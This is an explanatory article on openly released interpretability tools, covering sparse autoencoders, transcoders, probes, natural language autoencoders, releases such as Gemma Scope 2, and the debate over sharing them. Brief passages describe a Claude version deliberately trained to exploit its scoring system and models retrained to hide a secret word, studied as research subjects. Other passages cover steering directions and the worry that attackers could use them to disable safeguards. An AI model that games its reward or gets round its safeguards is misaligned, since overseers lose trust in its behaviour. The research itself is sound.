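# Open interpretability artifacts: sharing dictionaries, probes and activation data for AI safety research

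## What is shared and how each kind of artifact works

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside an AI model as it turns input text into output text. Researchers train tools that read a model's internal numbers, and some publish the tools along with their papers. An interpretability artifact is a published tool or dataset of this kind. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen team have released artifacts, as have universities, start-ups and individuals. By autumn 2026, Neuronpedia, an open-source website for browsing artifacts, held more than five terabytes of material.

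Researchers disagree about how much publishing these artifacts helps make AI safe. Much of the disagreement depends on what a person gets from a download and what else they need to make it work.

### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Qwen3-8B is a mid-sized open-weight model from Alibaba, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it. It has 36 layers and its lists are 4,096 numbers long, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the report on a set of tools for Alibaba's models. Counting only one list per layer, the model therefore produces about 147,000 numbers for each token.

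Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token to another, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Both parts add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which carries information up through the model. A researcher can record activations from the attention output, the MLP output, or the residual stream.

An individual unit (a neuron) often doesn't stand for a single concept. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes neurons as mixtures of many unrelated concepts. The paper gives the usual suspected cause, that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept across many of them. Most of the tools below therefore assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern across the whole list of numbers, and finding these directions is the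 difficult part.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Each learned direction is a feature, and the full set is a dictionary. The definitions below follow *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on Google DeepMind's largest release.

The encoder comes first. It takes an activation x, a list of n numbers, and computes a score for each of M features:

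f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a grid of learned weights with one row per feature, b_enc is a list of learned offsets, and σ is a rule that sets most of the scores to zero. The number of features, M, is much larger than n, the number of values in an activation. For example, the Qwen team's SAEs for Qwen3-8B have about 64,000 features for activations of 4,096 numbers, a ratio of 16 to 1.

Two versions of σ are in common use. The top-k rule keeps the k highest scores and zeroes the rest; the Qwen team released dictionaries with k set to 50 and to 100. Google DeepMind uses JumpReLU, in which every feature has its own learned threshold θ:

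JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

Top-k fixes the number of active features per token in advance, while JumpReLU allows more active features on complex tokens than on simple ones.

The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions d₁, d₂ and so on. The rebuilt activation x̂ is the offset b_dec plus the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its score.

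Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. Training adjusts the weights over a very large number of activations so as to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ times the number of active features, which researchers call L0. Raising λ makes the SAE use fewer features to describe each activation, so the description is shorter and easier to read but the reconstruction is less accurate. A top-k SAE doesn't need the second term because its rule already fixes the number of active features.

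A count of active features changes in jumps, so ordinary training, which follows slopes, gets no signal from it. McDougall and colleagues therefore learn the thresholds using a smoothed estimate of the slope. They replace the plain count with a penalty that grows as the square of the distance from a target, which lets them publish dictionaries with roughly 10, 50 or 150 active features per token. They also penalize features that fire too often, and an aggressive version of this penalty removed every feature that was active more than 10% of the time.

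Two standard measures assess how closely the reconstruction x̂ matches the original activation x. The fraction of variance unexplained is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. Delta loss is how much worse the model predicts text when x̂ replaces x while the model is running. A reconstruction can score well on the first measure and poorly on the second, because a small error may fall in a direction that strongly affects the model's predictions.

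### A worked example

In a simplified example without offsets, activations have only two numbers, and an SAE has learned three directions of length one: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.71, 0.71). The encoder scores each feature by multiplying the activation and the feature's direction entry by entry and adding the results. The activation is x = (3, 1).

The scores are 3 for d₁, 1 for d₂, and 0.71 × 3 + 0.71 × 1 = 2.84 for d₃. Under a top-k rule with k = 1, the SAE keeps only d₁'s score of 3. The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0), and the squared error is (3 − 3)² + (1 − 0)² = 1. If the SAE had kept d₃ instead, it would have returned about (2, 2), with a squared error of about 2.

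In the same example, describing x with d₁ alone gives a loss of 1 + λ, while describing it exactly with d₁ and d₂ gives a loss of 2λ. When λ is above 1, the shorter description has the lower loss, so the SAE's description omits the second component of the activation.

The example also shows why the encoder needs its own weights. With k = 2 and the scores above, the rule would pick d₁ and d₃, and the decoder would return about (5, 2), an error of 5. Because the two directions overlap, the reconstruction counts the same content twice. McDougall and colleagues start training with an encoder that mirrors the decoder, as in this example, and then let the two diverge so that training can correct such double counting.

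Steering uses a feature direction to change what the model does. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength. With h = (3, 1), d = d₂ and α = 2, the new activation is (3, 3). With α = −1 it is (3, 0), which removes the feature. The model continues computing from the new activation, and its parameters don't change. If d₂ were a direction for formal language, a positive α would tend to make the reply more formal.

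The Qwen team describes finding the right d in a dictionary of 64,000 by collecting two sets of texts, one with the property of interest and one without it, and looking for the features whose average activity differs most between them. If the features have labels, researchers can search those instead.

### Transcoders, probes, activation data and labels

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but an SAE reconstructs the activation it is given, while a transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output, y, from the MLP's input, x. Its training loss is ‖y − ŷ‖², where ŷ is the prediction, again with pressure towards few active features. The transcoder therefore approximates the MLP's complicated computation with a short list of features. If researchers also hold attention fixed, they can calculate the direct effect of one feature on a later one by multiplication and trace chains of cause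 and effect. A skip transcoder adds a term, W_skip x, to handle the linear part of the MLP's computation, leaving the features to cover the rest.

Cross-layer transcoders deal with a nuisance in this scheme: the same concept often turns up as a separate feature in layer after layer. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues built at Anthropic, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstruction at layer ℓ sums the contributions from all layers up to it:

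ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), for ℓ′ from 1 to ℓ

where a(ℓ′) stands for the feature scores at layer ℓ′. When they swapped their largest cross-layer transcoder into an 18-layer test model in place of the MLPs, it produced the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. A crosscoder applies the same idea to SAEs. It learns one dictionary for the activations of several layers at once.

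Transcoders are usually used to produce an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced one another in producing a given output. Ameisen and colleagues gave their model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group. Each path ran through features that promote the word's first letter to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Raw graphs can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the method prunes them. The default settings cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained.

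A probe is much simpler. It is a classifier that reads an activation and estimates whether one chosen property is present, for instance whether the text is deceptive. The common linear form is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w is a learned direction, b an offset and p a probability. On the toy activation (3, 1), a probe with w = (1, −1) and b = −1 gives w·h + b = 1 and p = 0.73. Training a probe takes examples that someone has already labelled, which an SAE does without. It is also far cheaper than training a suite of dictionaries.

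An activation dataset stores activations together with the text that produced them, and sometimes with labels. For *CLT-Forge*, a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) needed about 20 terabytes to store the activations of a one-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of web text. They reduced this to around 4 terabytes by rounding the numbers more coarsely and compressing the files, though the rounding introduced some error. Researchers can instead recompute activations whenever training needs them, which saves disk space but repeats the computation.

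Feature labels are short descriptions of what a feature seems to represent. Language models write nearly all of them, because there are millions of features, too many for people to label by hand. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model being studied and save the passages on which a feature is most active. A language model then reads those passages and describes what they have in common. McDougall and colleagues test a label by giving a model the description and a shuffled set of passages, and having it pick out the ones on which the feature is active. Rarely active features tend to score better on this test. Google DeepMind appropriately hedged its caption for one feature, writing that it "seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a label can pass its test on one body of text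 and fail on another.

A dictionary and its labels form a feature map. A similar map can be made from neurons, without a learned dictionary. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that MLP neurons can be described better than most of the field had supposed, and their company, Goodfire, has put a neuron atlas online.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that skips the dictionary and the labels and turns an activation straight into a passage of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two modified copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with a gap in it. The activation goes into the gap where the numbers for a word would normally go,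 and the verbalizer generates a description. The other copy, the activation reconstructor, gets the description and nothing else. It keeps only the model's layers up to the one under study, and a final learned step converts its result into a list of numbers. Training minimises

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z the description and AR the reconstructor.

This uses the same logic as an SAE, with English in place of the dictionary. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so there are no labeled examples to train on. But a description that is good enough to reconstruct the activation must contain information about it.

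Plain copies of the model make a poor starting point, because a model that hasn't been trained to take an activation in place of a word responds with nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut passages of text at random points and have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise what came before the cut. They train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. At this stage the pair typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

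The verbalizer is then trained by reinforcement learning. It produces several descriptions of each activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one, and descriptions that lead to smaller errors earn a higher reward. The reconstructor is trained at the same time by ordinary regression. The finished tools explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far in style keep them in English. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

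A natural language autoencoder can also supply steering directions, through edits to its descriptions. In one of the paper's demonstrations, the first line of a rhyming couplet ends "had to grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 ends the second with "rabbit". The autoencoder's description at the line break already mentions a rabbit, before the model has written any of the second line. The researchers edited this description to mention a mouse, a house and cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the results as a steering direction. Adding that direction at the line break changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

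The same description also mentioned a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt. Inventions like this are common. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language companion to the paper, advises reading the output for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method. False statements about the model's internal reasoning are much harder to catch than false statements about the text, which readers can easily check against the text itself. The tool is also slow, since it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads.

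The activation oracle, a close relative, answers questions about an activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as a single copy of the model, lightly retrained on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction said. Researchers can only collect known answers for matters they already understand, which limits the oracle. The question can also act as a hint. An oracle asked whether the user is Russian may produce a plausible guess without using the activation.

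Anthropic released its training code and a set of trained autoencoders for open-weight models. Others have since used the same method to train their own. For example, the baseline in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is a new autoencoder for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, trained on public web text.

### What a large release contains: Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. In its announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the company called it the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory to that date. The release covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models: 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Each size has a pretrained version, which continues text, and a version tuned for chat. The tools for each of the ten models are a separate download.

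Every layer of all ten models has its own tools. Four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, have a wider choice of settings. In the 27-billion-parameter model, these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. The table gives the contents as McDougall and colleagues list them. Width is the number of features in the dictionary, and the last column is the target number of features active on a token.

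| Tool | Where it reads | Widths | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, every layer | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
| SAE, four layers | The same three places | 16k, 64k, 256k; also 1m on the residual stream | 10, 50, 150 |
| Transcoder, every layer | MLP input | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
| Transcoder, four layers | MLP input | 16k, 64k, 256k | 10, 50, 150 |
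| Crosscoder | Residual stream of the four layers together | 64k, 256k, 512k, 1m | 50, 150 |
| Cross-layer transcoder (270M and 1B models only) | MLP inputs of all layers | 256k, 512k | 50, 150 |

Transcoders come with and without the skip term. A single layer of one model has 12 SAEs and 8 transcoders, counting only the tools that cover every layer. For one combination of width and sparsity in each of the richer sets, Google DeepMind also included runs from different seeds, the random starting points of training.

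McDougall and colleagues trained the dictionaries for the pretrained models on text from the same mix that Google used to train Gemma 3. To make the dictionaries for the chat models, they trained each of these further on conversations, using prompts from two public collections and replies that the Gemma chat models generated. They also used Matryoshka training, which makes the first part of a dictionary work as a smaller dictionary in its own right. This reduces a known fault in which a broad feature fails to fire where it should because a narrower feature fires instead.

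The user downloads a set of weight files with names such as "layer_12_width_16k_l0_small". Each holds the encoder and decoder weights, the offsets and the thresholds, and a small configuration file records the exact sparsity. A few lines of Python load the weights. The download page, Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, suggests widths of 64k or 256k and a medium number of active features for most purposes. For tracing chains of features, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by the team that built the tools, recommends skip transcoders on all layers and says a width of 16k may be better because the computation grows so quickly. The labels are hosted separately on Neuronpedia's website, which has explanations and example passages. Visitors can also look at features and steer some models there without downloading anything.

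### What an artifact depends on

The name of a weight file includes most of what the artifact depends on. A dictionary for layer 12 of the 4-billion-parameter chat model describes activations at that layer of that model, and it can give wrong results on another. For example, a second model could learn the same two concepts as the toy model but store them in the opposite order. Text that gave (3, 1) in the first model would then give (1, 3) in the second. The old dictionary would process these numbers without an error, but it would pick d₂ as the strongest feature and return the wrong label. Real models differ in much more complicated ways than a swap of two numbers. For Google's newer Gemma 4, the research group Decode Research trained new SAEs, which Neuronpedia lists under May 2026.

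An artifact made for one model can partly carry over to that model's close relatives. The dictionaries for chat models in Gemma Scope 2 could start from those for the pretrained models because chat training leaves much of a model's internal layout unchanged. Natural language autoencoders also partly carry over. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied them, unchanged, to twelve retrained copies of their models, each of which hints at a secret word without saying it. The autoencoders' descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of the positions read. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) also reports largely successful transfer to retrained copies, across four models from three families.

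Using an artifact built for one model on an unrelated model requires an adapter. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) kept a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B unchanged and trained small adapters to convert other models' activations into a form the autoencoder can process. A classifier that sorted the resulting descriptions by the behaviour they reflected was right 85% to 94% of the time, compared with 95% on the autoencoder's own model. This is a good result, but training the adapters requires activations from each new model.

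A dictionary's features also depend on its training text, because it has features only for what appeared there often enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE on generic text and used it on a version of Claude that Anthropic had deliberately taught to exploit known faults in the system that scores its answers. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the underlying idea of exploiting the scoring system. Qwen-Scope's training text came from its developer's in-house collection.

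Every formula above starts from an activation, x or h. Someone who can reach a model only through a chat window or a commercial interface normally sees only text, so they cannot run the encoder or probe on the model's activations, or add αd to them. They have a list of labelled directions but cannot tell when any of them is active. For this reason, the models listed on Neuronpedia are open-weight ones, from Google, Alibaba, Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI and others. Anthropic trained natural language autoencoders on several Claude models for its own research, but the ones it published are for other developers' open models. Activation datasets include the activations, so a researcher can use them to train a probe or an SAE without running the model, although checking the result by steering still requires the model.

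## The case for open release

Groups that publish dictionaries mostly argue that a full suite is expensive to train but almost free to copy, so one laboratory can pay for it and many others can use it. In *Gemma Scope*, the paper on Google DeepMind's first large release, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote that the high cost of training a suite limits research outside industry. They contrasted SAEs with probes and steering vectors, which a small group can make itself. McDougall and colleagues made the same comparison for Gemma Scope 2, after another year of cheaper methods and faster chips.

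Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, extends the argument to software. Websites and code libraries also take a lot of work to build, so Decode publishes its code and data under a licence that lets anyone copy and change them. It hopes users will contribute improvements. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives away dictionaries and the library it uses to train them. Alibaba's Qwen team describes *Qwen-Scope* as "an open foundation for community-driven interpretability research".

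### What Gemma Scope cost

Google DeepMind trained the first Gemma Scope on its Gemma 2 models, which have roughly 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues count more than 400 SAEs in the main release, or more than 2,000 if versions with different numbers of active features are counted separately. The 400 SAEs have over 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap. Training them took more than 20% of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes (over 22 million gigabytes) of activations to disk.

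Most of the stored data comes from covering every layer. The activations for 8 billion tokens take up about 100 tebibytes at one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model. Lieberum and colleagues recorded activations at three places in each of the model's 42 layers, so full coverage needs 3 × 42 × 100 = 12,600 tebibytes, or about 12 pebibytes, for this model alone. They thought this was worth doing because researchers need a dictionary at every step to trace a computation through a model.

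A dictionary with 16,384 features for the residual stream of the same model has about 117 million weights (2 × 16,384 × 3,584), or about half a gigabyte at four bytes each. The activations needed to train it on 4 billion tokens take up about 100,000 times as much space.

A single large project also has economies of scale. The team stored its activations on disk because keeping them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than recomputing them once, and several training jobs read from the same servers. Separate groups training the same dictionaries would each have to compute the activations again.

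In their announcement, McDougall and colleagues report that the second release involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first, and training more than a trillion parameters. Tools that span several layers are especially demanding. A cross-layer transcoder needs a separate decoder from each layer to itself and to every later layer. For a model with L layers, that makes L(L + 1)/2 decoders, so a 26-layer model needs 351, compared with 26 for ordinary transcoders. This is presumably why Gemma Scope 2 has cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

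### How much sharing saves

Suppose a suite costs C to train and n groups use it, including the group that made it. If each trained its own, they would spend nC between them. If one trains it and the rest download it, they spend C, ignoring the small cost of downloading. The saving is

nC − C = (n − 1)C

With C = 100 and n = 21, sharing saves 2,000, or twenty times the cost of the suite.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that all twenty of the other groups would have trained a full suite themselves. Most wouldn't have. A university group that can't store 20 pebibytes of activations would have studied a smaller model, trained a dictionary for one layer, or worked on something else. If only k of the other groups would have trained anything, at an average cost of c, sharing saves kc. For example, if four groups would each have spent 5 on a few layers, sharing saves 20, or 1% of what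 the simple formula gives.

The work of small groups suggests that c is often far below C. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, a January 2026 study, used SAEs for two small Qwen3 models. The researchers trained these SAEs themselves at selected layers, using EleutherAI's library and a public dataset, and left nearly all the settings at their defaults. The library's documentation, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, includes an example run that fits on one machine with eight GPUs. Alibaba's Qwen-Scope, released three months after the study, wouldn't have saved the researchers this work, because it covers neither of their models.

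Even C varies greatly between suites. Alibaba Cloud reports that the Qwen team trained its SAEs on 0.5 billion tokens, an eighth of the smallest amount used for Gemma Scope. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a suite for three models on 14 GPUs. This was still difficult, and when they wrote the paper they had finished only the first nine layers of the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

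The sixteen groups in the example that would have trained nothing save nothing. What they gain is research they couldn't otherwise have done. If v is the value of a group's work with the suite, minus the value of whatever it would have done instead, the total benefit to the other twenty groups is

kc + Σv

where the sum runs over the sixteen. Nobody has measured v. A group that could afford a suite and chose not to train one probably thought it was worth less than C, but a group that couldn't afford one may have valued it highly. And v is negative for any group that drops a better project because the dictionaries are there.

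Whether to subtract C depends on why the suite was trained. If a laboratory trains a suite for its own research, it has already spent the money, and publishing costs little more. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team released Gemma Scope 2 after it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", as it wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, and it hoped the suite would be useful to the community. The team probably trained much of that suite for other people, in which case the full cost counts against the release. In the example, the sixteen groups would have to gain research worth at least 80 in total, or 5 each, to cover that cost.

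This target isn't hard to meet if the research is good. But the strongest version of the argument then depends on what outsiders do with the dictionaries, and a large (n − 1)C isn't evidence of that. Even n is uncertain. At one point the download page for EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*, a set of SAEs trained on about 8.5 billion tokens, showed eight downloads in a month. Download counts are only a rough measure of use, but eight is low for SAEs trained on a popular model.

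### The releases in order

The first public dictionaries were for very small models. In late 2023 Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller released SAEs for all six layers of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model from EleutherAI. In their post, *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, they call the dictionaries "decent, but not amazing" and tell readers to start work with them and switch to better ones later.

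Gemma Scope followed in August 2024 and was the first release to cover every layer of models with billions of parameters. In October, *Llama Scope* (2024) added 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

On 10 January 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire released dictionaries for one layer of the same Llama model and one layer of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire also uses these dictionaries in its own programming interface for steering models, according to its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

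Circuit-tracer, a code library for making attribution graphs of open-weight models, came out on 29 May 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it as part of Anthropic's Fellows research programme, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia. In August, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced a set of open cross-layer transcoders and code for training more.

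Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. The Qwen team released Qwen-Scope in April 2026, with 544 dictionaries, two for every layer of seven models. Two of the models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token.

In June 2026, He and colleagues presented Qwen3-Instruct SAE, made by a different group at Alibaba with the Beijing Institute of Technology. It covers the chat versions of three Qwen3 models, whereas Qwen-Scope's Qwen3 dictionaries cover the base versions. When the paper appeared, the code and weights had not yet been released but were promised "in the coming months".

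One clear case supports the shared-cost argument. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) reports that the Gemma graphs in circuit-tracer use transcoders from the first Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind had trained those transcoders only for the smallest model and described them in an appendix. Nine months later, two researchers in another company's programme could build on them without training their own.

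The same record also includes much duplication. At least three groups trained and published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B: *Llama Scope*, EleutherAI and Goodfire. Some of this duplication was deliberate. For example, Goodfire trained on real chatbot conversations, while EleutherAI used web text. But if groups often need a dictionary trained their own way, a public one replaces fewer training runs than the formula assumes.

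### Checking a laboratory's findings

Supporters of open release also expect outsiders to find mistakes. This happened on a small scale with the Pythia dictionaries. Marks and Mueller published some wrong error figures and later corrected them. They also suspected that one set looked better than it was, because features that fired very often and that nobody could interpret accounted for much of its reconstruction. When a participant in the discussion under the post removed the 2,041 most active features from a dictionary of 8,192, the share of the model's performance that the dictionary preserved fell from 90% to 78%. Another reader suggested a change to the training schedule, which went into the public code.

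Circuit tracing gives a larger example. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that cross-layer transcoders give simpler graphs than transcoders trained one layer at a time. McDougall and colleagues trained both kinds for Gemma 3 and found the same thing. One of their test prompts, "The National Data Authority (N", closely copied Anthropic's example. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode jointly published further replications and extensions on Neuronpedia.

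These are good checks of the method but weaker checks of what a laboratory says about its own models. Someone who finds a sensible graph in Gemma has learned that the technique works there, but this would not reveal a mistake in an explanation of how Claude solves a problem. Lieberum and colleagues made the related complaint that much of the earlier SAE research used proprietary models that outsiders couldn't build on. An outsider can check specific findings only if the laboratory publishes both the artifact and the model it describes.

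A published artifact can differ from the one the laboratory used. Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from its Llama 3.1 8B dictionary before release, including features it considered harmful and dead features, which never fire. Outside researchers can't test claims about the features that were removed.

Within these limits, open release lets others check the artifacts, but whether they do is an empirical question. If most users trust the labels and start on their own projects, release will lead to little checking. A few public corrections show that people sometimes look closely, but they don't show how many errors go unnoticed.

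### Starting without a cluster

Training a suite of dictionaries takes specialised hardware, but using one takes much less. Browser-based tools require "no setup and no GPU", according to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*. Researchers who run dictionaries themselves can halve the memory needed by running both the model and the SAE with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Lieberum and colleagues found that this caused almost no loss of quality.

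Newcomers also benefit when a dictionary trained on one model works on a closely related one. Lieberum and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to reconstruct activations in the chat version. This harmed the chat model's predictions only slightly more than using SAEs trained on the chat model itself. A student who wants to study a chat model may therefore not need a new dictionary, although the reconstructions were less faithful when measured by the error in the activations themselves.

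The releases are also used in teaching. Google DeepMind published tutorials with both suites, and the *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* post says that ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, will move its exercises from the first suite to the second. For every student to do the same exercise, they all need access to the same dictionary.

Open release reduces the computing power needed for a first experiment. It is less clear whether it produces more good researchers, because computing power may not be what holds most newcomers back. The two developers of circuit-tracer, for example, benefited from open transcoders, but they also had places on a funded programme and mentoring from Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, two of the original method's inventors. A fair test would compare people who had only the tools with people who also had a mentor. Supporters of open release do not cite such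 a comparison.

### Studying the same object

Two groups that train their own SAEs get different dictionaries, and they have no simple way to tell whether feature 12 in one is feature 900 in the other. Sharing a dictionary avoids this problem. For example, "Layer 53, feature 50705" in a given Gemma Scope 2 dictionary is the same direction for everyone who downloads it, so one group can directly test another's claim about that feature.

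This works only if both groups use the same file. A paper that reports results "with Gemma Scope" could have used any of more than 2,000 SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues included many sizes partly so that others could study feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary splits into several narrower ones in a larger one. Two groups could look for the same concept, pick different dictionary sizes and reach different answers about whether the model has a feature for it.

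Groups that use the same dictionary can still disagree about its quality because they score it differently. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had no agreed measure of a good SAE, and McDougall and colleagues repeated this in the second report.

Groups that use the same dictionary also share its faults. Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on several kinds of text and got the best results on mathematics problems and the worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspect this is because the training text was mostly English. If ten groups used these dictionaries to study how Gemma handles French and all missed the same concept, their agreement would look like strong evidence, even though the dictionary could have caused every miss. Comparability therefore helps in testing claims about a particular dictionary, but it helps with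 claims about the model only if some groups also use other dictionaries or methods.

### From more research to safer AI

The final step in the argument is that more interpretability research will make AI safer. Google's announcement of the first suite, *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, calls open access, transparency and collaboration "essential for developing safe and beneficial AI". In the more cautious technical paper, Lieberum and colleagues call SAEs an immature technique and say that, if the approach succeeds, it could help researchers fix hallucinations, explain unexpected behaviour and prevent deception by AI agents. They wanted outside help partly to find out whether it would succeed.

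Their list of open problems includes whether SAEs find a model's true concepts at all, and whether they help with practical tasks when compared with fair alternatives. The second report's list also includes the need for tasks on which researchers can compare SAEs with simple baselines. This makes the case for release stronger than it first seems, because the field learns something useful even if outsiders use a free dictionary to show that a cheaper method works better. This is an expensive way to get a negative result, but a laboratory that kept its dictionaries private might take much longer to get one.

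When Anthropic released circuit-tracer, it cited its chief executive Dario Amodei's view that understanding of AI lags far behind progress in what AI can do, and said it hoped open tools would make it easier for more people to study models. Open tools will narrow that gap only if they speed up understanding more than they speed up capabilities, and the Qwen team's report gives reason not to assume they will. The team wants interpretability to become a practical way to improve models as well as audit them. Its demonstrations include training models to stop switching languages by accident or repeating themselves endlessly, and it lists the detection of deception and hidden objectives as future work. The same free dictionaries can be used for both purposes, and their publishers can't control which one users pursue.

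## The cases for caution: distorted research, faster capabilities and misuse

Critics of open release have three worries. Free artifacts may lead researchers to study the wrong things and to trust wrong answers. They may speed up the development of powerful AI more than they speed up work on controlling it. And they may show attackers how to disable a model's safeguards.

These worries rest on different assumptions, so a person can hold one without the others. Distortion is most serious if dictionaries describe what a model does poorly. Faster capabilities are a concern mainly if dictionaries are accurate, because a misleading description of a model doesn't help anyone improve it. Misuse requires only a few directions that work, which even a mediocre dictionary could contain. Someone who thinks SAEs work well may worry about capabilities but dismiss misuse because attackers have easier methods.

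### How free artifacts could distort research

A free dictionary does harm if a research group drops a better project to use it. It isn't obvious why a group would do this. If researchers weigh only what the world would learn from a project against the resources it needs, reducing the resources needed for one project can't worsen their choice, because all the old options are still open.

The distortion argument therefore needs another premise, that the rewards of research don't track its value. A paper may count about equally towards a job or a grant whether it studies a convenient model or an important one. Suppose a researcher can choose between two projects, and a laboratory then releases a dictionary for one of the models:

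| | Model with a free dictionary | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward to the researcher | 6 | 6 |
| Value for AI safety | 3 | 8 |
| Cost before the release | 5 | 4 |
| Cost after the release | 1 | 4 |

Before the release, the researcher gains 6 − 5 = 1 from the first project and 6 − 4 = 2 from the second, so they choose the second. Its net value for safety, after subtracting its cost, is 8 − 4 = 4. After the release, the researcher gains 6 − 1 = 5 from the first project, which can now use the free dictionary, and switches to it. The net value for safety falls to 3 − 1 = 2, so the field is worse off even though the researcher's costs have fallen.

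These figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If the project with the free dictionary were worth 6 for safety instead of 3, switching would raise the net value from 4 to 5. The argument is strongest when the models with dictionaries are poor stand-ins for the models that matter. There is some reason to expect this, because the suites tend to cover models older and weaker than the leading closed ones. A laboratory needs time to train a suite, and outsiders can use it only on open-weight models.

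Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that most work in the field covers three families of models, so its findings may not generalise. Shared artifacts could easily reinforce this concentration, though the observation doesn't show that they caused it. Once many papers use a suite, later groups have a good reason to use it too. For example, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests labels from Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope because it aims to audit the tools that practitioners actually use.

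A suite also makes some questions easier to study than others. With SAEs, researchers can easily see which directions are active on a given token. SAEs help much less with a behaviour that develops over a long conversation, so researchers may neglect it even if it matters more.

Labels can also mislead researchers. Because a label reflects only the passages on which a feature is most active, it may describe the feature's weaker activity badly. Labels can also lose their caveats as people repeat them. A researcher who reads on a website that a feature "seems to" represent deception might call it the deception feature in a paper, and someone summarizing the paper might then write that the model knows when it is lying. Researchers are also more likely to check a surprising label than one that fits their theory, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that fit their expectations.

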